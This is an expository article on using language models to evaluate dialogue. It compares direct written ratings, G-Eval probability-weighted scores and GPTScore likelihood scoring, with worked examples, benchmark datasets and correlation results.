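# Language models as dialogue evaluators: direct ratings and probability-weighted scores

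## Rating a dialogue with a language model

Dialogue evaluation is the task of judging the quality of a conversation or of a single reply in it. Chatbot developers need these judgments to compare two versions of a system or to choose settings during training. Human ratings are the most trusted, but they are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have long wanted a program whose scores come close to them. Since 2023 the usual candidate has been a large language model, a program that predicts text one piece at a time. In this role it is called a judge model. It receives the conversation with a written instruction, such as a request to rate the last reply's relevance from 1 to 5, and some part of its output becomes the score.

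Researchers have continued to use language models as dialogue raters as newer models have replaced the early ones. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding assistants that have to talk with a user, uses a judge model to rate whole conversations for naturalness and coherence on a three-point scale. Those ratings agreed substantially with human ratings on naturalness and moderately on coherence. Judge models can also compare two replies and pick the better one. *RankJudge* (2026) divides existing frameworks into pairwise ones, which make such comparisons, and pointwise ones, which score each item separately. A pointwise score can come from the rating the model writes or from the model's underlying token probabilities.

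### Why comparison with a reference reply fails

A program can score a machine translation by counting how many words and phrases it shares with a reference, which is one good translation written by a person. BLEU is the best-known measure of this type. It works fairly well for translation because good translations of the same sentence resemble each other.

Good replies often don't share words with the reference reply. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speaker who suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot's reply is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both are acceptable, but they have no words in common, so the chatbot gets a BLEU score of 0. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem because one context allows many acceptable replies.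 Liu and colleagues also measured how well such scores correlate with human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The best measure reached 0.36 on Twitter conversations, and none correlated reliably on technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. When they split the human raters into two halves, the ratings from each half correlated at about 0.95.

Word-overlap scores are also easy to inflate. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, combined the ten most common words and punctuation marks in a dialogue dataset into a meaningless string and used it as the reply to every message. The string scored 3.6 points higher than a trained chatbot on one overlap measure.

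Collecting several references per context helps somewhat, but nobody can write down every good reply. Overlap measures sometimes get respectable results, but these depend heavily on the test set. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, found that METEOR, a relative of BLEU that also matches synonyms, correlated at 0.39 with human ratings on replies from a simple model and at 0.01 on a set from stronger systems. Their explanation is that overlap catches plainly irrelevant replies but can't rank decent ones. Zhao, Lala and Kawahara (2020), in *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators*, removed the human-written reference replies from the test items. The correlation for the reference-comparing half of an earlier evaluator, RUBER, then fell from 0.32 to 0.12, because much of its earlier result came from matching the reference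 with itself.

Researchers therefore turned to reference-free evaluation, where the score depends only on the context and the reply. They first trained special models for this, but human ratings to train on are expensive, and Yeh and colleagues warn that an evaluator can overfit to the topics and chatbots in its training set. A language model used as a judge needs only a prompt, so researchers don't have to train it on ratings.

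### Turns, whole dialogues and criteria

Evaluators can rate each reply in its context (turn-level evaluation) or the whole conversation (dialogue-level evaluation), and the two methods can rank speakers differently. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had crowd workers rate conversations in which a person talked with Google's chatbot Meena, the older chatbot Mitsuku, or another person. Meena's individual replies scored higher than the humans' on every criterion, with an overall rating of 4.19 out of 5 against 3.85, but the humans scored higher over whole conversations, 4.60 against 4.11. Meena's replies were interesting and specific, but its conversations lacked variety and depth.

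Raters usually score several criteria separately:

- relevance: whether the reply fits what came before it
- coherence: whether the text makes sense and, over a whole dialogue, keeps a good flow
- engagingness: whether the reply is interesting and invites the other speaker to go on
- groundedness: whether the reply makes use of a fact that the speaker was given

An overall rating combines several qualities, and raters weight them differently, so no judge model can match every rater at once. In the crowd workers' ratings, relevance, interest and fluency contributed most to the overall impression of a reply. Among the dialogue researchers who rated replies for *USR*, one gave the most weight to naturalness, while another gave more weight to the use of knowledge.

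### How a model produces probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

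Suppose a judge model has read the movie conversation, the reply about the Turing film, and an instruction to rate relevance from 1 to 5. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that only the tokens 3, 4 and 5 have a meaningful chance of coming next, and we give them invented raw scores of 2, 3 and 1, respectively.

| Next token | Raw score | Probability | Log-probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
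|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.245 | −1.41 | 0.117 | 0.307 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.665 | −0.41 | 0.867 | 0.506 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.090 | −2.41 | 0.016 | 0.186 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability, so it is never positive. Programming interfaces report probabilities in this form.

Temperature is the number that the raw scores are divided by before softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most probable token, while one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here 4, and a temperature of 0 does the same in practice. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 this judge model would write 3 about a quarter of the time.

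The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the model gives the opening tokens "Oh", "sure" and "!" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the three together have a probability of 0.02. Adding the natural logarithms of the token probabilities gives −3.91, the logarithm of 0.02, and avoids the extremely small numbers that come from multiplying many probabilities.

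### Three ways to get a score

| Method | Tokens read | How they become a number | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discrete scoring | The rating token that the judge model writes | The digit is the score | 4 |
| Probability-weighted scoring (G-Eval) | All possible rating tokens, with their probabilities | Multiply each rating by its probability and add up | 3.85 |
| Response-likelihood scoring (GPTScore) | The tokens of the reply under evaluation | Add or average their log-probabilities | −3.91 for the first three tokens |

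*GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) is based on the assumption that a model assigns higher probability to good text than to bad text when the prompt describes what good means. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) prompts the model to fill in a rating form.

Surveys often group GPTScore and G-Eval together because both use token probabilities. *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) does this too, and contrasts both with direct scoring. However, the two methods differ greatly. GPTScore uses the probabilities of the reply's own tokens, and the judge model never gives a rating. G-Eval uses the probabilities of the rating tokens, so it is much closer to direct scoring and differs from it only in the last step. The weighted scores tested in the paper are averages over the ratings 1 to 5, so the results apply to G-Eval's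 method but not to GPTScore's.

The names are inconsistent in other ways too. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) uses the name GPTScore for the probability of a closing "Yes" in answer to a question about a summary, which is again a judgment token. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) scored replies with open models in a similar way, dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". This is probability-weighted scoring on a two-point scale, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. FED is the name of both a dataset and a method. The method measures how likely the chatbot model DialoGPT is to answer the reply with a set remark such as "That is really interesting!", rather than the probability of the reply itself or of a rating.

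Averaging repeated direct ratings also gives a coarse estimate of the mean of the score distribution. GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities in early 2023, so Liu and colleagues had it write 20 ratings at temperature 1 and used the frequency of each rating in place of the probabilities. In the example above, 20 draws would give roughly five 3s, thirteen 4s and two 5s, which average 3.85. Zhang and colleagues averaged five written ratings from each commercial model.

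If an interface does report log-probabilities, they must be exponentiated before they can serve as weights, as in the formula that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for G-Eval. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Very Large Language Models on Dialog Evaluation* (Huynh, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), an early paper to use weighted ratings, instead gives a formula that divides each log-probability by the sum of the log-probabilities. Taken literally, this formula would give the least likely rating in the example, 5, a weight of 0.57 and the most likely rating a weight of 0.10. It may be loose notation rather than what their program computed, but readers could easily copy the mistake.

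### Human ratings to compare with

Meta-evaluation tests an evaluator against human ratings, and the result is normally a correlation between −1 and 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks instead of scores, so only the order matters. Kendall correlation is the share of item pairs that the two sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. The measures differ in how they handle ties, which matters a lot when one method gives whole numbers and another gives decimals.

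Dialogue researchers repeatedly use four sets of rated replies. FED is the set of Meena, Mitsuku and human conversations described above. The two sets released with *USR* draw on Topical-Chat, where speakers work given facts into the conversation, and PersonaChat, where each speaker plays an assigned character. The fourth set, from Zhao and colleagues, takes its contexts from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday small talk.

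| Dataset | Rated items | Scales | Raters per item | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FED | 372 replies and 124 whole dialogues | Mostly no/somewhat/yes; overall 1–5 | 5 crowd workers | Spearman 0.52 to 0.84, after outlier removal |
| Topical-Chat (USR) | 360 replies to 60 contexts | 0–1 or 1–3; overall 1–5 | 3 dialogue researchers | Spearman 0.49 to 0.72; overall 0.72 |
| PersonaChat (USR) | 300 replies to 60 contexts | Same as Topical-Chat | 3 dialogue researchers | Spearman 0.30 to 0.81; overall 0.66 |
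| DailyDialog (Zhao) | 900 replies to 100 contexts | Appropriateness 1–5 | 4 crowd workers | Krippendorff's alpha 0.43 raw, 0.82 after outlier removal |

Published counts differ slightly. Yeh and colleagues list 300 and 240 replies for the *USR* sets because they leave out the original human replies. Zhang and colleagues count 375 replies and 125 dialogues in FED.

The agreement figures are inflated because ratings were discarded. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Zhao and colleagues classed their raw alpha of 0.43 as not good, and reached 0.82 by discarding 895 of 3,600 ratings, about one per reply. FED's procedure was just as drastic. Mehri and Eskenazi dropped the rating furthest from the mean if it lay more than half a standard deviation away. The furthest of five ratings always does, unless all five are equal, so the rule removes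 a rating whenever the workers disagreed at all. *ComperDial* (2024), a newer set with 10,395 rated replies, reports an alpha of 0.56 for single replies and 0.62 for dialogues. When *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) compared different groups of raters on the same dialogues, alpha rarely passed 0.5. A judge model with a correlation of 0.6 may be closer to the level of a single human rater than the trimmed figures suggest.

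Papers use different names for the same criteria. The *USR* raters judged whether a reply was natural, maintained the context, was interesting and used the given fact. *G-EVAL* calls these criteria naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. So "coherence" on Topical-Chat refers to how well one reply fits its context, while on FED it covers a whole conversation.

On Topical-Chat, four of the six replies to each context come from one small model under different sampling settings. Raters gave these replies average overall scores between 2.3 and 2.8, while the two human replies averaged 4.3 and 4.8. An evaluator that could only tell the human replies from the model's would already correlate fairly well with the raters, especially since dialogue evaluations usually compute one correlation over all replies in the set.

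In *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024) argue that these benchmarks reward detecting faults that current chatbots rarely have. In one FED context, a speaker who chats with clients online is asked what service that is. GPT-4 gives Mitsuku's reply, "Is there only one?", a relevance score of 2, and gives replies by Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B a 5 each. Three experts also read 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 and found no fluency problems, only faults in coherence and common sense. Topical-Chat was still used after this criticism, for instance in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025).

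## Direct scoring: asking the judge for a number

Direct discrete scoring needs no token probabilities, so the work lies in writing the prompt and in reading the number out of the answer.

### From the prompt to the score

A scoring prompt contains the conversation, the reply to be scored, the criterion, the scale and the required output format. Prompts differ most in how much detail they give about the criterion and scale. Some define the criterion and describe every level of the scale (for example, 2 means the reply is on topic but doesn't answer the question). Others only name the criterion and give the lowest and highest ratings.

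The judge model then writes its answer, usually with greedy decoding or at temperature 0, so that the same prompt gives nearly the same rating each time. Some current models don't allow this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) set the temperature to 0 for two of its three main judge models, but ran GPT-5.6 Luna at its fixed temperature of 1. Models that reason before answering also need a high output limit. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allowed such models 8,192 to 16,384 tokens instead of 1,024, because their reasoning could use up the smaller limit before the rating appears.

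Next, a program extracts the number. If the prompt asks for a single number, the program can take the first integer in the output. This goes wrong when the model adds words. For example, the program would extract 1 from "On a scale of 1 to 5, this is a 4". It would also truncate 4.5 to 4. JSON, a text format with named fields such as {"relevance": 4}, avoids both problems as long as the output is complete and well formed.

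Some outputs contain no valid number. In *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation*, Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate whole dialogues, but it sometimes rated every reply separately, so they used the average. Averaging changes what the score measures, since good single replies can make a poor conversation, as Meena's did. Less often, ChatGPT ignored the task and continued the conversation, so they repeated the request until they got a rating. Repeating the request is unreliable at temperature 0, where it mostly returns the same text.

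Such failures have become rare. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judge models rate school essays and could read a score from every response in 110,571 calls. Some scores were not permitted values, such as 100 where only multiples of 40 were allowed. Sunkavalli rounded these to the nearest permitted value, taking the lower one in a tie, and kept the original scores on record.

A failed request loses more ratings when one JSON object holds all the ratings for an item. Rao and Callison-Burch sent each judge model 1,021 requests of this type, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered all of them completely. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on five, returning no output for four and JSON that broke off partway for one. These five failures lost 24 ratings. In two other outputs, one rating was missing or duplicated, and the program discarded only that rating.

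### Three designs from 2023

Papers that use unweighted ratings usually cite *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023); NLG is natural language generation. Lin and Chen (2023), in *LLM-EVAL*, designed their prompt specifically for dialogue, as did Mendonça and colleagues.

| Design | Main judge model | Scale | Criteria per call | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ChatGPT (website) | 0–100, or one to five stars | 1 | Free text containing a score |
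| Lin and Chen | Claude v1.3 | 0–5 with one decimal, or 0–100 | 4 to 11 | JSON |
| Mendonça and colleagues | ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 1–5 | 1 | A single number |

The prompt from Wang and colleagues names the task and the criterion, defines the criterion, and labels both ends of the scale. For consistency, 0 means "inconsistency" and 100 means "perfect consistency". ChatGPT answered with a score and some explanation, and simple rules extracted the number. On SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, the 0–100 version had an average Spearman correlation of 0.425 with human ratings. A second version, which asked for a star rating, reached 0.417, and the best earlier measure reached 0.385. Wang and colleagues did not test dialogue, so their paper shows how to set up the method but not how well it works on conversations. They also ran the prompts on the ChatGPT website at its default temperature,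 which makes the results hard to reproduce.

LLM-Eval gets all its ratings in one call. Its prompt begins with a JSON schema, a description of the fields that the output must have, and continues with the instruction to score, the context and the reply. The schema explains relevance only as "relevance score in the range of 0 to 100", so the prompt never defines the criteria. With Claude v1.3, no reference reply and the 0–5 scale, the overall ratings had these correlations with human ones:

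| Dataset | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Topical-Chat (USR) | 0.583 |
| PersonaChat (USR) | 0.480 |
| FED, single replies | 0.509 |
| FED, whole dialogues | 0.714 |
| DSTC9, whole dialogues | 0.165 |

DSTC9 is a set of chatbot conversations from an earlier research competition. The trained evaluators in the same comparison did even worse on it, reaching at most 0.140, so the dataset may be partly the cause.

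A finer scale didn't help on average. Over six datasets, the 0–5 and 0–100 versions reached average correlations of 0.468 and 0.470, though on Topical-Chat the 0–100 version fell to 0.499. The decoding method had a larger effect. On two other dialogue sets, Claude v1.3 averaged 0.384 with greedy decoding and 0.328 with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens (here, those that together hold 90% of the probability). Lin and Chen suggest that greedy output is more focused. A simpler explanation is that random draws add variation unrelated to the reply, which by itself lowers the correlation. ChatGPT with greedy decoding averaged 0.350, so changing Claude's decoding method lowered the correlation more than switching the judge model did.

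Mendonça and colleagues built their evaluator for the eleventh Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11), where teams rated conversations in English, Chinese and Spanish, as well as English conversations with paraphrased replies. They tried several prompts and kept one of the shortest kind: "Given the Context, evaluate from 1-5 the Response in terms of {aspect}." The second sentence is an instruction to give only a single score. The wording for whole dialogues is almost the same.

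| Average Spearman correlation, three languages | Single replies | Whole dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's ratings alone | 0.454 | 0.560 |
| The team's own trained evaluators | 0.359 | 0.428 |
| Both combined | 0.488 | 0.685 |
| Best result from outside the team | 0.366 | 0.505 |

Mendonça and colleagues spent about a day on the prompt and months on the trained evaluators. The prompt did less well on whole dialogues with paraphrased replies, where ChatGPT's ratings scored 0.249 and the organisers' baseline scored 0.480.

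They also found that the ratings were not fully repeatable at temperature 0. Over three runs on appropriateness, the mean absolute deviation was 0.0182. On the 1–5 scale, this would result if about 4% of the replies had a rating one point off in one of the runs. They also rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, and if the figure refers to that scale, the share would be about 16%.

In every case where ChatGPT and the human raters differed by more than three points, ChatGPT gave the lower rating. One reply correctly said that a company called Weed made the first oversized tennis rackets. The raters gave it 4.7 for appropriateness, but ChatGPT gave it 1, explaining that the mention of "weed" might seem inappropriate. Part of the pattern may arise because, when most human ratings are high, ChatGPT has little room to rate a reply three points higher. However, Rao and Callison-Burch also found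 judge models from 2026 to be stricter than people on dialogue. All three main judge models in their tests gave lower average ratings than the human raters on both FED sets and on PersonaChat, though not on Topical-Chat.

### One value dominates

*G-EVAL* describes two weaknesses of written ratings. One digit usually dominates, such as 3 on a 1–5 scale, and models usually write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals.

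Newer models' scores still cluster, but often on a different value. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate 2,284 of its own answers from 0 to 5, and it gave 78.9% of them a 5. More than half of these were answers to mathematics, science and programming questions, where a correct answer deserves the top score. But the average was also about 4.9 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests that mostly have no single correct answer. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Girrbach, Su and colleagues tested 12 judge models on pairs of replies in which one was known to be better. Some gave even the worse replies an average between 7 and 8 on a 1–10 scale.

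The score a judge gives most often depends on the model and the task. On a 1–10 scale for mathematical solutions, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that Qwen3 models' scores clustered near 10, while GPT-OSS models used most of the range. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a preference for 4 in one case, and found that reordering the rubric or changing the score labels mostly left the distributions intact. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, cites earlier work in which judge models avoided both ends of the scale. So it isn't safe to assume that a judge model is generous, or to correct every model's ratings in the same way.

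Greedy decoding makes the clustering worse. If the model gives the rating 4 a probability of 51% for one reply and 95% for another, both replies receive a 4. These ties make replies harder to rank. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B gave both replies in a pair the same rating in 42.5% of cases.

Kim and colleagues also show that models use familiar numbers even when these don't fit the scale. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini wrote 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, although 7.0 is only 80% of the way up the scale. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, its most frequent rating was 4.6. The model can therefore write decimals when the limits of the scale contain them, but its ratings still aren't spread evenly. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that finer scales improved GPT-4's results on SummEval but warned of a bias towards round numbers.

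Stating in the prompt what the highest rating means helps somewhat. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to use the maximum for a fully correct, perfect answer. They then counted how often its rating differed from its rating on the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points, after rescaling to 100 points. For the 6.2–7.2 scale, the instruction reduced this share from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard. It is much clearer what counts as perfect for a mathematics problem than for a conversation.

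Clustering matters less when the aim is to compare whole systems. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate eight models on six different scales. Average scores changed by up to about 10 points out of 100 from scale to scale, but the order of the eight models stayed the same on both test sets.

### Several criteria in one call

When a judge model writes several ratings in one output, it reads the earlier ratings before writing the next, so a high score for coherence can raise the score for relevance. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* found that GPT-4's consistency ratings for summaries depended on the coherence rating earlier in the same output, strongly enough to make the results worse. Telling the judge to keep the criteria separate doesn't solve the problem. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges that read both text and images, included this instruction, but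 the models were still more likely to favour the same reply on every criterion when they judged all criteria together.

Sunkavalli measured this effect on essays in 2026. In educational testing, a halo effect means that a rater's overall impression influences the separate scores. Sunkavalli estimated it as the correlation left between the scores after a statistical model accounts for essay quality and rater strictness. For six cheaper judge models, the median correlation was 0.31 when one call scored all the criteria and 0.16 when each criterion had its own call. Trained human raters show the effect too. When two people and the judge models rated the same essays on the same criteria, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected person.

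Asking about each criterion in a separate call doesn't guarantee separate judgments either. Mendonça and colleagues did this, but ChatGPT still seemed to mix up content richness and relevance. It gave one reply a 1 for content richness where the human rating was 5, and explained mainly that the reply was vague and confusing. Their prompt, like LLM-Eval's, names the criterion without defining it, so a definition might have helped.

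LLM-Eval's tests on the USR and FED sets use only the overall rating, so their correlations don't show whether the other five to ten ratings in each output measure different things.

The main reason to combine criteria in one call is cost. Rao and Callison-Burch tested the same judge models with a separate call for each criterion and with one call per item, using nine sets of rated texts, including FED and the two *USR* sets. Combining the calls reduced the number of requests from 5,003 to 1,021. It cut the cost by about 45% for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only by 18% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, possibly because different providers handled the requests. Cost fell less than the number of requests because the model still has to reason about every criterion and write a rating and explanation for it. The results showed little sign of a loss in accuracy. The judge models differed significantly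 from Jev, a classifier-like model used as a fixed reference, in 8 of 27 comparisons with separate calls and in 7 with combined calls.

Combined calls are therefore reasonable when only the overall rating matters. Separate calls are safer for finding out whether a chatbot is, say, relevant but dull.

### The case for direct scoring

Direct scoring works with any model that can write a number, even if its interface doesn't return token probabilities. ChatGPT's interface didn't return them in March 2023, so Mendonça and colleagues would have needed repeated sampling to compute a weighted average. A direct score takes one call, while the sampling version of G-Eval took 20. Direct scoring loses this advantage when the interface returns probabilities, because G-Eval can read them from a single output.

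A written rating is easy to check. A developer can read the prompt and the output together, find the conversations the model rated 1, and compare those ratings with the human ones. If the model explains its rating, the explanation can reveal a fault in the prompt or the model. However, an explanation written after the rating may not give the actual cause.

Whole numbers also suit rubrics that describe each level. If 3 means "answers part of the question" and 4 means "answers all of it", a score of 3.85 matches neither description. With written levels, researchers can count how often the judge model picks the same level as people do. Rao and Callison-Burch did this in September 2026, scoring one criterion per call on samples of 10% or 20% of each dataset. For comparison, they scored each human rater against the rounded average of the others.

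| Exact agreement with human ratings | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | A single human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FED, single replies | 57.7% | 60.6% | 59.5% | 63.8% |
| FED, whole dialogues | 46.7% | 56.9% | 46.9% | 64.9% |
| Topical-Chat (USR) | 62.5% | 65.6% | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| PersonaChat (USR) | 60.6% | 60.6% | 57.8% | 72.6% |

On Topical-Chat, the judge models agreed with the group of human raters about as often as a single rater did. They were 3 to 6 points behind on FED's single replies, 12 to 15 on PersonaChat, and 8 to 18 on whole FED dialogues. LLM-Eval, by contrast, had its highest correlation on whole FED dialogues. A judge model can rank conversations almost correctly and still give many of them the wrong rating, for instance because it is stricter than the human raters.

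## GPTScore: scoring a reply by how likely the model finds it

Ratings that a model writes out cluster on a few numbers. Response-likelihood scoring avoids this because the log-probability of a text can take almost any value, so two replies rarely get the same score. However, the score may have little to do with the reply's quality.

### FED: the likelihood of a follow-up remark

Mehri and Eskenazi's FED metric is the forerunner in dialogue research. In it, DialoGPT, a model trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit, plays the user. If a reply is interesting, DialoGPT should be more likely to answer "Wow! Very interesting." than "That's really boring."

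Mehri and Eskenazi wrote up to four positive remarks and between one and four negative ones for each of 18 criteria. The score for a criterion is:

score = Σ log p(positive remark | context, reply) − Σ log p(negative remark | context, reply)

Suppose a criterion has one positive remark and one negative remark. After reply A, the positive remark has a log-probability of −9 and the negative one −12, so A scores −9 − (−12) = 3. After reply B, the values are −11 and −10, so B scores −1. The two remarks are the same for both replies, so a remark's length or general frequency can't favour either reply.

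With the larger DialoGPT model (762 million parameters), the overall score correlated at 0.209 with human ratings of single replies and at 0.443 with ratings of whole dialogues. By criterion, the correlation was 0.408 for interesting replies and 0.476 for depth of topic, but only 0.152 for relevance and 0.116 for consistency. Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the difference to the training data. Reddit has both interesting and dull posts, and people react to the difference, but they seldom remark on whether someone is consistent. Negative remarks also work better than positive ones, since a user may complain that a reply is irrelevant but is unlikely to praise it for being relevant.

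Mehri and Eskenazi also warn that developers could game the metric by building a chatbot whose replies invite the right remarks.

### GPTScore's formula

GPTScore drops the follow-up remarks and scores the text under evaluation directly. Fu and colleagues define it as:

GPTScore(h) = Σ w_t · log p(h_t | h_1, …, h_(t−1), T(d, a, S)), summed over t = 1 to m

Here h is the reply, h_t is its t-th token, and m is the number of tokens. The prompt T(d, a, S) is a template filled with a task description d, a definition a of the criterion, and the context S. Each token has a weight w_t, but Fu and colleagues weight all tokens equally.

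The paper's example for the fluency of a summary shows the template most clearly. The prompt is "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text:", followed by the article and the marker "Tl;dr". The summary comes next, and the program adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. A dialogue version could ask for a relevant reply to a conversation, then give the conversation and the reply. The judge model processes the finished text once, and the program reads off the probability of each token in the reply.

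GPTScore has no rating scale, so the criterion can affect the score only through the wording of the prompt. Fu and colleagues see this as the method's main attraction, because a new criterion needs only a new sentence. The prompt can also include a few example texts. An earlier measure, BARTScore, uses the same kind of weighted sum with a smaller model, BART, but without an instruction. It needs further training to do well.

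The effect of the criterion wording was small, however. Fu and colleagues ran 19 models on SummEval with and without the instruction. These are the average Spearman correlations:

| Criterion | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.380 | 0.402 |
| Consistency | 0.404 | 0.414 |
| Fluency | 0.358 | 0.372 |
| Relevance | 0.313 | 0.322 |

Most of the correlation was present even when the prompt mentioned no criterion. The probability of a summary seems to reflect a general plausibility related to all four criteria, and naming one of them in the prompt shifts the probability only slightly towards that criterion.

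### Sum or average

"Equal weights" can mean setting every w_t to 1, which makes the score the sum of the log-probabilities, or to 1/m, which makes it their average. The sum and the average can rank replies differently.

Take a speaker who suggests going to see a movie, and two possible replies with invented values:

| Reply | Tokens | Average log-probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No thanks." | 3 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
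| "I hate films, let's go for a walk instead." | 12 | −0.9 | −10.8 |

The short reply scores higher by the sum. The difference of 6.3 in log-probability means that the model gives it about 545 times the probability of the long reply. The long reply scores higher by the average, because its tokens have a typical probability of 0.41 (e to the power of −0.9), against 0.22 for the short one.

A log-probability is never positive, so each additional token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. Summed scores therefore penalise detail, and may largely measure brevity when replies vary in length. Averaging removes this automatic penalty but rewards predictable padding. If the short reply continues with "Have a nice day." and those five tokens average −0.3, its sum falls to −6.0 but its average rises to −0.75. Its average is now higher than the long reply's, although the added sentence doesn't improve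 the answer.

The formula in the paper is a sum. In the README for the released code, Fu and colleagues explain how to choose the model and switch the instruction and examples on or off, but they don't state whether the program adds or averages. Anyone who reuses the code on replies of different lengths should check this first. The choice between adding and averaging doesn't affect the ranking in the published dialogue results.

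### What the dialogue experiment scored

Fu and colleagues tested GPTScore on the FED dataset, using five versions of GPT-3. The main text describes the usual method, which scores the reply given its context, but the dialogue prompts in the appendix use a yes/no question instead. The prompt tells the model to answer a question about a conversation between a human and an AI, such as "Are the responses of AI interesting?", with the options "(a) Yes. (b) No." The conversation follows, and the prompt ends with the words "Answer: Yes."

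The reply is now part of the conversation in the prompt, and the score comes from the probability of "Yes". This is a judgment token, as in G-Eval, and it is the same for every item, so the number of terms in the sum doesn't depend on the reply's length. The published correlations therefore show that a model is more likely to answer "Yes" when the reply is good, not that good replies are more probable than bad ones.

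These are the average Spearman correlations over ten criteria for whole dialogues and eight for single replies. DynaEval is a dialogue evaluator that needs training.

| Evaluator | Whole dialogues | Single replies |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.058 | 0.128 |
| FED | 0.204 | 0.119 |
| DynaEval | 0.398 | 0.256 |
| GPTScore, text-ada-001 (350 million parameters) | 0.253 | 0.161 |
| GPTScore, text-babbage-001 (1.3 billion) | 0.213 | 0.099 |
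| GPTScore, text-curie-001 (6.7 billion) | 0.286 | 0.254 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-001 (175 billion) | 0.543 | 0.383 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-003 (175 billion) | 0.135 | 0.328 |

Only text-davinci-001 clearly beat the trained evaluator. It outscored text-davinci-003 by 0.408 on whole dialogues and 0.055 on single replies. The paper's text swaps these two gaps, and the version that Fu and colleagues published in 2024 still contains the mistake. The table is right, because its averages match the scores for the individual criteria.

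The published version also gives the sample size, 100 items per dialogue dataset. With so few, a single correlation of about 0.3 has a margin of error of nearly 0.2 either way. The gap on single replies could easily be chance, but the gap on whole dialogues is too large to be.

Some of the prompts were poorly worded. One asks whether the responses are "generic or specific to the conversation" but again allows only yes or no, so "Yes" could mean either. For this criterion text-davinci-001 reached only 0.214, compared with 0.501 for interesting replies. The questions for single replies also ask about "the responses of AI" in general rather than the one reply that the human raters judged.

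### Why the newer model did worse

OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-003 on human feedback, training it towards answers that people preferred. On whole dialogues it was worse on all ten criteria, though one might expect this tuning to make it a better judge. Two of its correlations were negative: −0.066 for diversity and −0.101 for inquisitiveness. Fu and colleagues write that they can't explain the result without more information from OpenAI about the model and its training.

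The paper's other results narrow down the possible causes. On SummEval, where the program did score the summary itself, the two models were about equal. With the instruction, text-davinci-003 was ahead on relevance (0.381 against 0.343) and coherence (0.434 against 0.401), and behind on consistency (0.449 against 0.475) and fluency (0.403 against 0.410). So tuning on human feedback had not made the model's probabilities useless for evaluation in general. The problem seems specific to the dialogue task, and the yes/no prompt is probably the cause.

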